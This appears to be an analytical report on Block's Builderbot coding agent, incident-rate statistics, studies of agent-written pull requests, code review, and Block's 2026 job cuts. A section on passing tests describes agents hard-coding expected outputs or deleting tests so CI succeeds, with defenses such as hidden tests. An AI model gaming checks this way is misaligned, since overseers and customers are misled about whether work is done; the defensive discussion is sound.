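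It is less certain that finished work has grown along with the models' abilities. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (November 2026) reports the finding in its title and criticises earlier comparisons between agents for mixing up the effects of the model, the tool and the people using it. Its result is compatible with the jump after Opus 4.5, since a developer can make many more commits without completing more work. A better model may write a feature correctly on the first attempt, but this saves little time if the feature then waits a week for approval.

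## Errors, incidents and code review

Block also reported in its May letter that "incident rates after a production code change" were over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter. It credited both its AI investments and a "broader focus on reliability", without saying how much each contributed. It said the rate had kept improving in the two months after the job cuts.

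### Why the rate can fall without fewer failures

The incident rate is the number of failures that follow production code changes, divided by the number of changes. It can fall because there are fewer failures or because there are more changes. If the rate drops 40% while the number of changes rises 50%, the company has 90% as many failures as before (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9).

Smaller changes have this effect too. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and ten of them cause incidents, a rate of 10%. If the team then splits every change in two, the same ten faults are spread over 200 changes and the rate falls to 5%, although customers see just as many failures. Adding many low-risk changes, such as library updates, would lower the rate in the same way.

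An increase in the number of changes probably can't fully explain Block's 70% drop in incidents per change. For the number of incidents to stay the same, Block would have needed 3.3 times as many changes as a year earlier. On the most generous reading of its figures, changes per engineer in April were 3.5 times the previous September's. With 40% fewer engineers, that is only 2.1 times as many changes in total. Block has not published its totals for early 2025, but it probably had fewer incidents.

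Much of the improvement came before 2026, however. The rate in the first quarter of 2026 was about 30% of the rate a year earlier and about 60% of the rate in the fourth quarter of 2025. The rate had therefore already fallen by about half before the job cuts and the spring surge in changes per engineer. Block has not said when Builderbot began merging changes, so it is unclear how much of the earlier fall the system could have caused.

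Block also hasn't defined an incident. Both quarters it compared included a serious outage. Square (2025) reports that a routine update to a bundle of security certificates on 26 February 2025 stopped payment systems from communicating properly with their databases. Square and Cash App payments failed for about 40 minutes. On 5 December 2025, an outside provider released a faulty update to its security tools, and Square's payments, web and mobile services were down until the provider recovered. The certificate update might count as a production code change, but the provider's update probably wouldn't, since Block had changed nothing. Each outage would count as one incident at most, regardless of how many shops lost sales.

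### Outages at Square and Cash App in 2026

Square and Cash App blamed suppliers for two of their outages in 2026. In May, Cash App traced slow checkouts on Cash App Pay to a third-party cloud provider. On 15 July, some Square sellers could not take Visa and Mastercard payments for about three hours. *Payment Disruption* (2026), a copy of Square's notices on the outage-tracking site IsDown, attributes this to a payment processing partner.

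The companies published no cause for the other outages. On 4 February, a Square disruption affected customer searches, online shops and some payments. Square's engineers found the cause, but it does not appear in the notices in IsDown's *Service Disruption* (2026). IsDown also lists a Square disruption of about 1.4 hours on 17 March. On 26 May, Cash App had problems with payments between people, card transactions, investing and bitcoin. The first and last notices in Cash App's *Service disruption* (2026) are 73 minutes apart.

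Square had two more disruptions in November, according to outages.live's *Square* (2026). One on the 4th affected payments and orders, and one on the 7th affected orders and restaurants' kitchen screens.

None of these notices mentions Builderbot or any code change. There is no public evidence that Builderbot caused an outage, but the notices contain too little detail to rule it out.

The number of outages doesn't show a dramatic improvement either. IsDown's *Cash App Outage History* (2026) lists 29 in the 12 months to mid-May, or about seven every 90 days. In the 90 days to late November, IsDown (2026) counted eight, with a median length of just under two hours. These counts include suppliers' failures and depend on what Cash App chooses to announce, so they can't disprove Block's claim about incidents per change. But they do suggest that customers haven't seen anything like a 70% fall in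 outages.

### How often people accept agents' pull requests

Block has not published an error rate for Builderbot's own changes. The nearest evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of pull requests from public GitHub projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 of these pull requests, written by five commercial agents in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). Maintainers merged 71%. The rejected ones tended to be larger and to fail more automated (CI) checks.

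That average mostly reflects one product, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of those from the other four agents combined. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the same agents with people who worked on the same projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Maintainers merged 76% of the people's pull requests.

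Good pull requests are sometimes rejected. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises earlier research, lists duplicated work, abandonment by reviewers and failed tests among the common reasons. Pull requests can also be merged without careful review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) looked at pull requests meant to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the agents' requests and 65% of people's. The median time to merge was less than two minutes for an agent's request, compared with more than two and a half hours for a person's. Two minutes is hardly enough to read such a change, let alone test it, although the person who merged it may have been directing the agent while it wrote the code.

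### Reverts, bug fixes and security flaws

Kraishan also followed merged changes for 90 days to see how often someone reversed them.

| Author | Pull requests merged | Merged changes reversed within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
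| People | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain, and in opposite directions. The measure is rough. Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched the messages on later edits to it for mentions of reversals, so some of those edits may have reversed a different change to the same file. The search also misses faults that someone fixed without mentioning a reversal. People also choose which jobs to give each agent, and an agent with easy jobs will have fewer reversals.

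On security, Kraishan searched the added code for eight kinds of risky pattern, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were also far longer, so they were more likely to contain a match.

A study of a later period, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), was less favourable to agents. It tracked individual lines of code in 182 public projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, later edits changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as people's. But within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines, compared with 2.7% of people's. People made more than half of those fixes to agents' code. An automated scanner also raised 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line for agents'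 code as for people's.

The two security results are compatible because Kraishan counted pull requests with at least one match, while Xia and Miller used a different tool, covered a later period and counted warnings per line. Neither study confirmed that an attacker could exploit the flaws.

The bug-fix result also depends on how researchers decide which edits are bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found this when they tried Xia and Miller's approach on their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They also followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and ran 88 analyses of how long the lines lasted. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in one project often change together, as when a team decides to replace a 5,000-line module. Once the researchers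 allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. Code from agents that work under closer supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

These studies do not show that agents in general write better or worse code than people. Results vary more between agents, and between projects, than they do on average between agents and people. The studies also cover other products, mostly older models, and public projects that do not handle payments. Builderbot could do better than any of the agents studied because Block gives it detailed notes and checks, or worse because Block's code is harder to change safely.

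Code review may explain some of the differences between projects. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more upkeep, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each extra ten percentage points of unreviewed merges went with about 6% more upkeep. Projects that skip review more often may differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that review prevented the problems.

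### Changes that nobody reviews

Companies seem to be merging more code without review as they use more AI. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Pull requests merged without any review, by a person or an AI tool, rose 31.3%. This is a relative increase. If Faros measured shares, a team that used to merge 10% of its pull requests without review would now merge about 13% that way. Faros doesn't give the actual starting percentage.

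Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about things they haven't measured. It also reports that incidents per pull request rose 242.7%. Other writers often repeat this figure, but it doesn't fit easily with the rest of Faros's data. Monthly incidents rose 57.9%, and each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. With the same number of developers, incidents per pull request would have risen about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36). The number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half to produce a 242.7% rise. Probably the measures cover different sets of companies, or a few teams with extreme changes pulled up the average.

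The average pull request also grew by 51.3%, and a larger change has more room for mistakes. This effect is the opposite of the dilution that could make Block's incident rate look better. Faros plans to examine whether the rise in incidents persists after accounting for size. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the data, so the report is mainly about AI-assisted changes and offers little evidence about systems like Builderbot.

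More incidents don't necessarily mean worse code, because the extra volume of changes can overload the systems that handle them. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reports that one outside tracker put GitHub's uptime at 86% for a month in 2026, which means more than four days of downtime. GitHub also had an incident that damaged data integrity. The newsletter attributes these problems to the load from AI tools. A company whose agents open thousands of pull requests needs test machines and code storage that can handle them.

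Public projects often merge an agent's work without a human reviewer. Amplifying (2026), which tracks agents on GitHub, found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests in May and early June, and for 54.5% of 268 between mid-July and mid-August. The samples are small, and a developer who reads an agent's work and merges it directly may leave no record of a review.

### What one person can check

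Block says that people make the final decision on Builderbot's changes, but the value of that decision depends on how much time they have to review each one. Reviewing 1,500 pull requests a week at 20 minutes each would take 500 hours, the full-time work of 12 or 13 people. This is manageable if Block spreads the work across a few thousand engineers, who would each approve less than one a week. It is harder to manage when a single request to Builderbot produces hundreds of changes.

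Suppose an engineer asks Builderbot to move 300 services to a new library, and it opens one pull request per service. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. The engineer is more likely to read 20, find nothing wrong and approve the rest. If six of the 300 contain a mistake, a random sample of 20 will miss all six about two times in three.

A person in this position can still check some things well, such as whether the migration makes sense, whether Builderbot has edited any tests, and whether Block can reverse the change quickly. They can also release it to a few services first and watch for failures. But they cannot vouch for every line, even if a rule requires them to click "approve" 300 times.

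Agents' code is also hard to review because it often looks better than it is. Faros describes it as well named and consistent with the code around it, with any faults hidden in the logic. In a New Relic survey, 94% of technology leaders rated AI-generated code higher than human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents after release. The survey records opinions, and New Relic has a commercial interest in concern about incidents because it sells software for monitoring live services. However, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found a similar problem in real reviews. Reviewers often missed recurring security weaknesses in the changes they merged, while they rejected other changes over minor issues.

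### Who is accountable when several people steer

Usually, one engineer writes a change and another approves it, so it is clear whom to ask when something breaks. Builderbot lets several people direct the same change in a Slack thread. In the earlier tip example, a Cash App engineer asked for the change and a Square engineer corrected the plan. If a third person approved the pull request and the amounts turned out wrong, each of the three could reasonably think one of the others had checked them.

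Hyrax's *Builderbot Breaks the Audit Trail* (2026) describes three ways this could go wrong. The reasons for a change may stay in the chat, where the next engineer to work on the service won't find them. Two people may give the agent incompatible instructions, which it tries to combine into code that passes the tests but suits neither. Nobody may be able to tell afterwards who decided the change was correct. Hyrax sells a code review tool, and it cites no case in which any of this happened at Block. Hyrax also assumes that Block keeps no link between the thread and the pull request, which Block has neither confirmed nor denied.

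The risks are still plausible, and Hyrax's remedies would take little effort. Each pull request would include the original request, any later instructions and the agent's plan. Only one person could direct the agent, though others could comment. A named person other than whoever started the thread would read the change and accept responsibility for it. The single-director rule has a drawback. The Square engineer's warning about tips was useful because anyone could step in, but under Hyrax's rule the Cash App engineer would have had to notice the comment and pass it on.

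Naming an approver helps only if that person could have found the fault. If an engineer approves 300 changes in an afternoon, blaming them would do little to prevent the next failure. It would make more sense to hold responsible whoever decided that one person could approve so many. Block is responsible to its customers for its payment systems whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

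AI review is an obvious answer to the shortage of human attention. An AI reviewer can read all of Block's roughly 10,000 weekly changes and apply the same checks to each one. AI tools already review most proposed changes at Block, and the practice has spread elsewhere. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review had overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents.

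The reviewing agent may misunderstand the same things as the agent that wrote the code, and so miss its mistakes. Suppose agents write 100 faulty changes, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the faults it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 20 get through. But if 30 come from a mistaken belief that both agents share, such as the idea that a tip can't change after payment, the reviewer catches none of those. It catches 56 of the other 70, so 44 faults get through instead of 20.

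A second reviewer of the same kind would catch all but about three of the 14 remaining ordinary faults and would still miss the 30 shared ones. To catch those, Block would need a reviewer that works from different information, such as an engineer on the team that owns the service. A different model might help, unless it relied on the same faulty notes.

Human colleagues also share blind spots, particularly if they learned the system from the same documents. The scale is larger with agents, because one wrong line in a shared instruction file could affect every agent that reads it. Block could measure the problem by planting known faults in test changes and counting how many its reviewers find, but it has published no such test.

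### Passing the tests without doing the task

Agents sometimes satisfy the tests without solving the problem. Suppose the only test for the café owner's receipts prints one at ten past midnight on 1 March and checks the date. An agent could correct the calculation, add a line that prints "1 March" for exactly those inputs, or delete the test. CI would report success in all three cases, but only correcting the calculation would fix the café owner's receipts.

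Block has not said how often Builderbot writes code that passes tests without being correct. This is worth checking because Builderbot revises its code in response to CI results. Repeated revision will eventually produce code that passes many tests, but the quickest way to pass them may not be the right one. Even if only 1% of its 1,500 weekly merges had this fault, 15 changes a week would appear finished when they were not.

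Block could keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, so that code written to fit the visible tests would fail the hidden ones. It could also require a person to review any pull request that changes or removes a test. To check the receipts, someone could print one after midnight on a date that no test mentions.

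## The job cuts at Block and the evidence on developer employment

### The cut of 26 February

On 26 February 2026, Block announced that it would cut its workforce from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Its gross profit for the previous quarter was up 24% on a year earlier. In prepared remarks to investors, Jack Dorsey said that AI tools had changed how to run a company and that a much smaller team using them could do more. He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

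Estrada (2026) reported in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* that laid-off employees received 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service. They also got six months of healthcare and $5,000, and their shares continued to vest through May. Terms could differ outside the United States.

Block's shares closed at $54.53 on the day it announced the job cuts and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*), a gain of about 26%. The gain doesn't show that investors believed the argument about AI, because Block had also reported a strong quarter and raised its profit forecast, and cutting 4,000 salaries increases profit whatever the reason for the cuts.

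The 15% figure was not part of the public case for the cut, because Block first published it in May. The only coding measure that management gave in February was the 40% rise in production code shipped per engineer since September. That rise alone would not have justified so large a cut. If each engineer ships 1.4 times as much, 71 engineers can do the work of 100, which allows a cut of 29%. To cut more than that, Block had to expect more gains, give up some work or believe that some of its staff weren't needed.

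Dorsey and Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, describe the decision differently. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Dorsey and other leaders asked how few people they would need to keep services running, satisfy regulators and meet their growth commitments. They went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in about three weeks. Ahuja told Estrada that it was "a two-year journey" and that leaders across the company had built their plans from the ground up, without a percentage target. Both accounts could be right if Block spent two years building tools and removing management layers, then settled the size of the cut in January.

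Block cut product, design and engineering the most, according to TBPN Digest's *Owen Jennings on Block's AI-Driven Restructuring* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Block's business lead. Block's accounts support this. Google's summary of them lists research and development expenses of $711 million in the last quarter of 2025, $1.04 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $609 million in the second. Severance probably made up most of the first-quarter increase of about $330 million. 商傳媒 reports a total restructuring cost of about $495 million, so roughly two-thirds of it may have gone to people in these jobs.

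The remaining engineers work in small squads of two or three people, according to TBPN Digest, or one to six, according to Chiang's notes in *Coexisting with AI* from another interview with Jennings. Chiang also writes that Block cut its management layers by 50% to 60% and its meetings by 70% to 80%, and that squads can move between products instead of staying with one for years.

a16z's *What Happens When a Public Company Goes All In on AI* (2026) summarises Jennings as saying that teams of three now do what teams of 14 used to. That would be a cut of almost 80%, about twice what Block made across the company, so it can't be typical unless Block now has many more teams. Jennings also said that people still review much of the work on Block's financial infrastructure, such as issuing cards and reconciling accounts. In those areas a squad of three has fewer people available to check what the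 agents write.

Coding agents don't explain the loss of managers. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) describes an essay in which Dorsey and Botha, a Block board member, argue that managers exist largely to pass information around, and that an AI system with a record of every decision, plan and problem could do this instead. Dorsey and Botha expected parts of the new structure to "break before they work".

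### The models that management credited

Jennings attributes the timing to a sudden improvement in AI models. According to TBPN Digest, he said that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 arrived in the last week of November or the first week of December 2025. He said these models let agents write production-quality code on their own, and that the reorganisation followed directly. Burleigh says Dorsey and his colleagues tried the same two models over the holidays at the end of 2025.

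Neither model was publicly available then. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives a release date of 5 February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) has the same date. Both came out three weeks before the cut and, by Dorsey's account, after the leaders had agreed that the company would have to change.

Most likely, the executives, or the people who summarised them, confused these models with the previous versions. Opus 4.6 came two months after Opus 4.5, as thezvi noted at the time in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, the software developer Simon Willison also dates the improvement to November 2025, calls it an "inflection point", and credits GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5. Block might have tried unreleased versions of the later models, but neither account mentions this.

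Jennings's main point still holds despite the mistake. Coding agents did improve sharply in late 2025, and people with no stake in Block noticed it. But by the correct dates, management had only about three months of experience with the improved agents, interrupted by the holidays, before it cut two in five jobs. In that time it could see that an agent can write a feature, but could hardly find out whether the feature is expensive to maintain. The 40% rise in code per engineer was also measured from September, so part of it came before the models credited with the change.

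Ahuja's favourite example has similar limits. Block used to need a full quarter to build a model that estimates the risk of lending to a customer, but Block (2026) reported that it built one for a "buy now, pay later" product in two days. This claim is much more specific than "months to days" because it names the work and gives both times. However, it covers only one project, which Block chose as an example because it went well.

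### Over-hiring and gross profit per employee

Many people suspected that Block was using AI as a label for correcting earlier overhiring, a practice often called "AI-washing", as in Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). Block grew from about 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, according to Futurism's *Block Bloat*. It had already gone through several rounds of layoffs before the February round, the first it blamed on AI. Sulat's *Block just mass-fired 4,000 people and called it progress*, a personal newsletter, lists an 8% cut in late 2023, about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged.

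Dorsey admitted on X that "we over-hired during COVID because I incorrectly built two separate company structures", referring to Square and Cash App, DL News reported. He said Block had corrected this in mid-2024. He also replied that over-hiring could not be the whole explanation, because Block had expanded into lending and banking over the same years and needed staff for both.

Ahuja answered "look at the data", meaning gross profit per employee. The table combines her figures with Sulat's for the years she skipped.

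| Year | Gross profit per employee | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $500,000 | Ahuja |
| 2021 | $519,000 | Sulat |
| 2022 | $482,000 | Sulat |
| 2023 | $578,000 | Sulat |
| 2024 | About $750,000, or $782,000 | Ahuja, Sulat |
| 2025 | About $1 million | Ahuja |
| 2026 | About $2 million (target) | Ahuja |

The figures partly support Ahuja. If the hiring spree had been the only problem, Block would have fixed it by the time the ratio returned to its 2019 level. By 2025 the ratio was twice that level, so when Block cut another 4,000 jobs, it was already far leaner than before the pandemic. However, 2019 may be a poor standard, since young companies often hire ahead of their income.

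The figures are much weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement. The ratio rose by about $200,000 between 2023 and 2024, when coding agents could do little and Block was only beginning to develop goose. Layoffs also raised the ratio. Block's 2025 gross profit of $10.36 billion came to about $1 million per employee, but it would have been about $800,000 with the 13,000 people Block employed in 2023. On these numbers, roughly half of the increase since 2023 came from higher gross profit and half from a smaller workforce.

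Higher gross profit doesn't necessarily mean employees are more productive, either. Block's lending has grown quickly, and the company counts loan losses as an operating expense, below gross profit. If it lends more, gross profit per employee can rise even if many of the new loans go bad. StationLM's *The a16z Show* notes that Nvidia and Meta came up in Jennings's interview as companies ahead of Block on this measure. Nvidia's position is due in large part to demand for its chips, which shows how much the ratio depends on what a company sells.

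The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict many of the same results. Block would keep running with lower costs whether agents took over the work of the 4,000 people or those people weren't needed. One way to tell the explanations apart would be to sample the lost jobs and check whether an agent, a remaining colleague or nobody now does each task.

TBPN Digest reports that AI handles 75% to 80% of Block's customer support chats without a person, with no fall in customer satisfaction. Answering these chats is a specific task that people used to do, so this is better evidence of replacement than anything Block has said about engineering. But support is not among the functions that Jennings said were cut the most.

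### What employees said

Some employees doubted the value of the AI tools before the February announcement. Staff quoted by WIRED, and then in Futurism's *Block Heads*, described low morale and fear for their jobs during earlier layoffs. Block required its employees to use AI, and one objected, "If the tool were good, we’d all just use it." Because use was mandatory, high rates of AI use at Block are poor evidence that employees found it helpful. The employee's objection doesn't prove that the tools were bad, since people may resist a useful tool out of habit.

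*Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (Bersin, 2026) reports that Business Insider interviewed seven employees after the announcement, and none was clear how the transformation would work. These seven, out of 10,000 employees, may not have known the plan, but at least some of them would probably have noticed if agents had already taken over two-fifths of the company's work.

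Debbie O'Brien joined Block weeks before the job cuts to help developers use AI agents, and worked on goose. A manager abruptly ended a training session and told everyone to check their email, but O'Brien did not learn for certain that she had lost her job until about 12:30 that night. Estrada (2026) describes this in *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job*, drawing on a video O'Brien posted the next day. O'Brien avoided blaming Dorsey or her managers, and thought other companies might soon face the same choice.

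Her case doesn't fit either explanation neatly. She wasn't part of the pandemic hiring, and her job was to spread the tools that were supposed to let Block run with fewer people. But Block was still filling such jobs weeks before the cut, which fits Dorsey's account of a quick decision.

A former head of communications at Block, whom *Block Bloat* names as Zamost, thought that nobody knew whether AI was the real reason for the job cuts, "not even Block itself". That is plausible, because a chief executive can sincerely believe that AI makes a cut possible and also be relieved to shed staff he regrets hiring.

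By mid-March, Block had already rehired about four of the 4,000 people it had cut, in engineering, recruiting and other departments, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One said that Block had called the layoff a "clerical error". Four rehires are too few to suggest that the cut had failed. Dorsey later said that the company had kept some spare staff in case it miscalculated, and that it had made some mistakes. Ahuja expected to keep hiring salespeople and engineers who specialise in AI.

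### Profits after the cut

Large job cuts raise profit for a while even at a company that uses no AI. Suppose a company has $100 million of gross profit, pays its staff $50 million and spends $30 million on everything else, leaving a profit of $20 million. If it cuts its wage bill by 40%, to $30 million, profit doubles to $40 million as long as customers keep buying. Most will for some time, because they are buying products that the larger staff built, and a café won't change its payment system the week after Square stops improving it.

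Block's results since February follow this pattern on its preferred measure, adjusted operating income, which excludes items such as restructuring costs. The second-quarter figures below come from SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from Shaju and Srivastava, 24/7 Wall St., and dpa-AFX's *Block Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026).

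| | Second quarter 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Third quarter 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $3.17 billion | +25% | $3.24 billion | +22% |
| Adjusted operating income | $864 million | +57% | $923 million | +92% |
| Net income | $89 million | −83% | $566 million | +23% |
| Contingencies, restructuring and other charges | $365 million | | $435 million | |

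Block also kept raising its forecast for gross profit growth in 2026, from 18% in February to 19% in May (Block, 2026) and 22% by November.

Net income, by contrast, fell by $449 million in the second quarter, but it is no better as a measure of AI's effect. Operating income fell by only $37 million, so most of the drop came from outside Block's operations. Block owns bitcoin worth about $772 million and records changes in its value as gains or losses. 品傳媒's figures imply a loss of about $261 million on the bitcoin in the first half of 2026, compared with a gain of about $119 million in the first half of 2025. Some of that change probably occurred in the second quarter.

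Block's net income rose by about $104 million in the third quarter, from $461.5 million in the same quarter of 2025, helped by a larger gain on bitcoin. That gain rose by $170 million before tax, from $59.6 million to $229.7 million, which is more than the whole increase in net income. 24/7 Wall St. reports that most of the $435 million in charges was money set aside for legal claims. Block's shares rose 15.3% the day after these results and closed at $87.63.

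Block's gross profit was about $580 million higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and its adjusted operating income was $443 million higher, so the costs deducted between the two rose by about $140 million. Losses on loans and payments alone rose by about $238 million. If adjusted operating income includes all of those losses, Block's other costs fell by roughly $100 million. That saving helped, but growth in gross profit, much of it from Cash App's lending, added far more to adjusted operating income.

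Gross profit grew 24% year on year in the quarter before the cut, then 25% and 22% in the two quarters shown above. Losing 4,000 people has not visibly slowed the business, which counts in Dorsey's favour, but the smaller, AI-assisted company has not visibly grown faster either. Block forecasts 15% growth for 2027, though larger companies usually find it harder to keep growing at the same rate.

The cost of the AI itself is mostly unknown, because Block's February remarks and the reports on its later results include no separate figure. Much of this spending probably falls under product development, which cost $27 million more in the third quarter than in the second.

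Quarterly product development spending fell 11% over the year, from $711 million to $636 million, a small drop for the part of the company that lost the most people. If pay made up 80% of the earlier figure and Block cut that pay by 40%, spending would have fallen to about $480 million, roughly $150 million less than Block actually spent. The difference could include AI models and computing, new hires, or higher pay for the people who stayed.

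### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Block is one of many companies that have linked job cuts to AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, and Block's cut alone equaled most of that monthly average.

The count relies on the reasons employers gave, which may not be the real ones. If it includes Block, it probably includes all 4,000 jobs, although Dorsey accepted that over-hiring had played some part. Employers may also have a reason to name AI after seeing how Block's shares responded. Other employers have an incentive to play down the link to AI, and an analyst quoted by Kurtenbach noted that some large companies had done so when they announced cuts.

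The count also leaves out reduced hiring. If a company used to hire 50 graduate programmers a year and now hires ten, the 40 lost openings don't appear as layoffs. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. That estimate shouldn't be subtracted from the layoff count, because the count adds up layoffs over three and a half years, while the estimate compares employment with a trend. Unemployed designers are also unlikely to move into construction.

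### Young developers

Payroll records show who has a job, so they don't depend on how employers explain job cuts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. They found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up.

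To test whether AI was responsible, the researchers compared young workers in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks with young workers in other jobs at the same company in the same month. If a company had hired too many people and cut every department by 10%, both groups would shrink equally and the comparison would show no effect. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI still fell 13% relative to those in the least exposed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

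This accounts for general over-hiring, but not for a company hiring too many programmers in particular. Technology companies over-hired programmers heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline began. The researchers found similar results when they left out technology companies, which makes this explanation less likely. The early start of the decline is still hard to attribute to agents, since the main coding tool in 2023 was autocomplete.

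Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared companies instead of occupations, using résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. They counted a company as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to build AI into its business. From 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, mostly because adopters slowed their hiring, while senior employment changed little. However, companies already planning to do without juniors may be more likely to invest in AI, so adopting it may not have caused the decline.

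*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on the pay or hours of Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, and ruled out average effects of more than about 2%. The study linked workers' survey answers to official records of pay and hours. Its data cover chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and an average over many workers can hide a large effect on a small group such as beginners.

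In 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that these occupations were hiring fewer young people. Both can be true because a graduate who can't get a first programming job and works in a shop instead isn't counted as unemployed.

The studies that find an effect mainly describe companies hiring fewer beginners, whereas Block dismissed thousands of staff at once. Block has not published the ages or seniority of the people it cut, so it is unclear whether beginners there fared worse than others. The payroll data also end in July 2025, before the improvement in models that Jennings described. If agents like Builderbot now do the small fixes that companies used to give new programmers, the effect should be clearest in hiring records from 2026 onwards.
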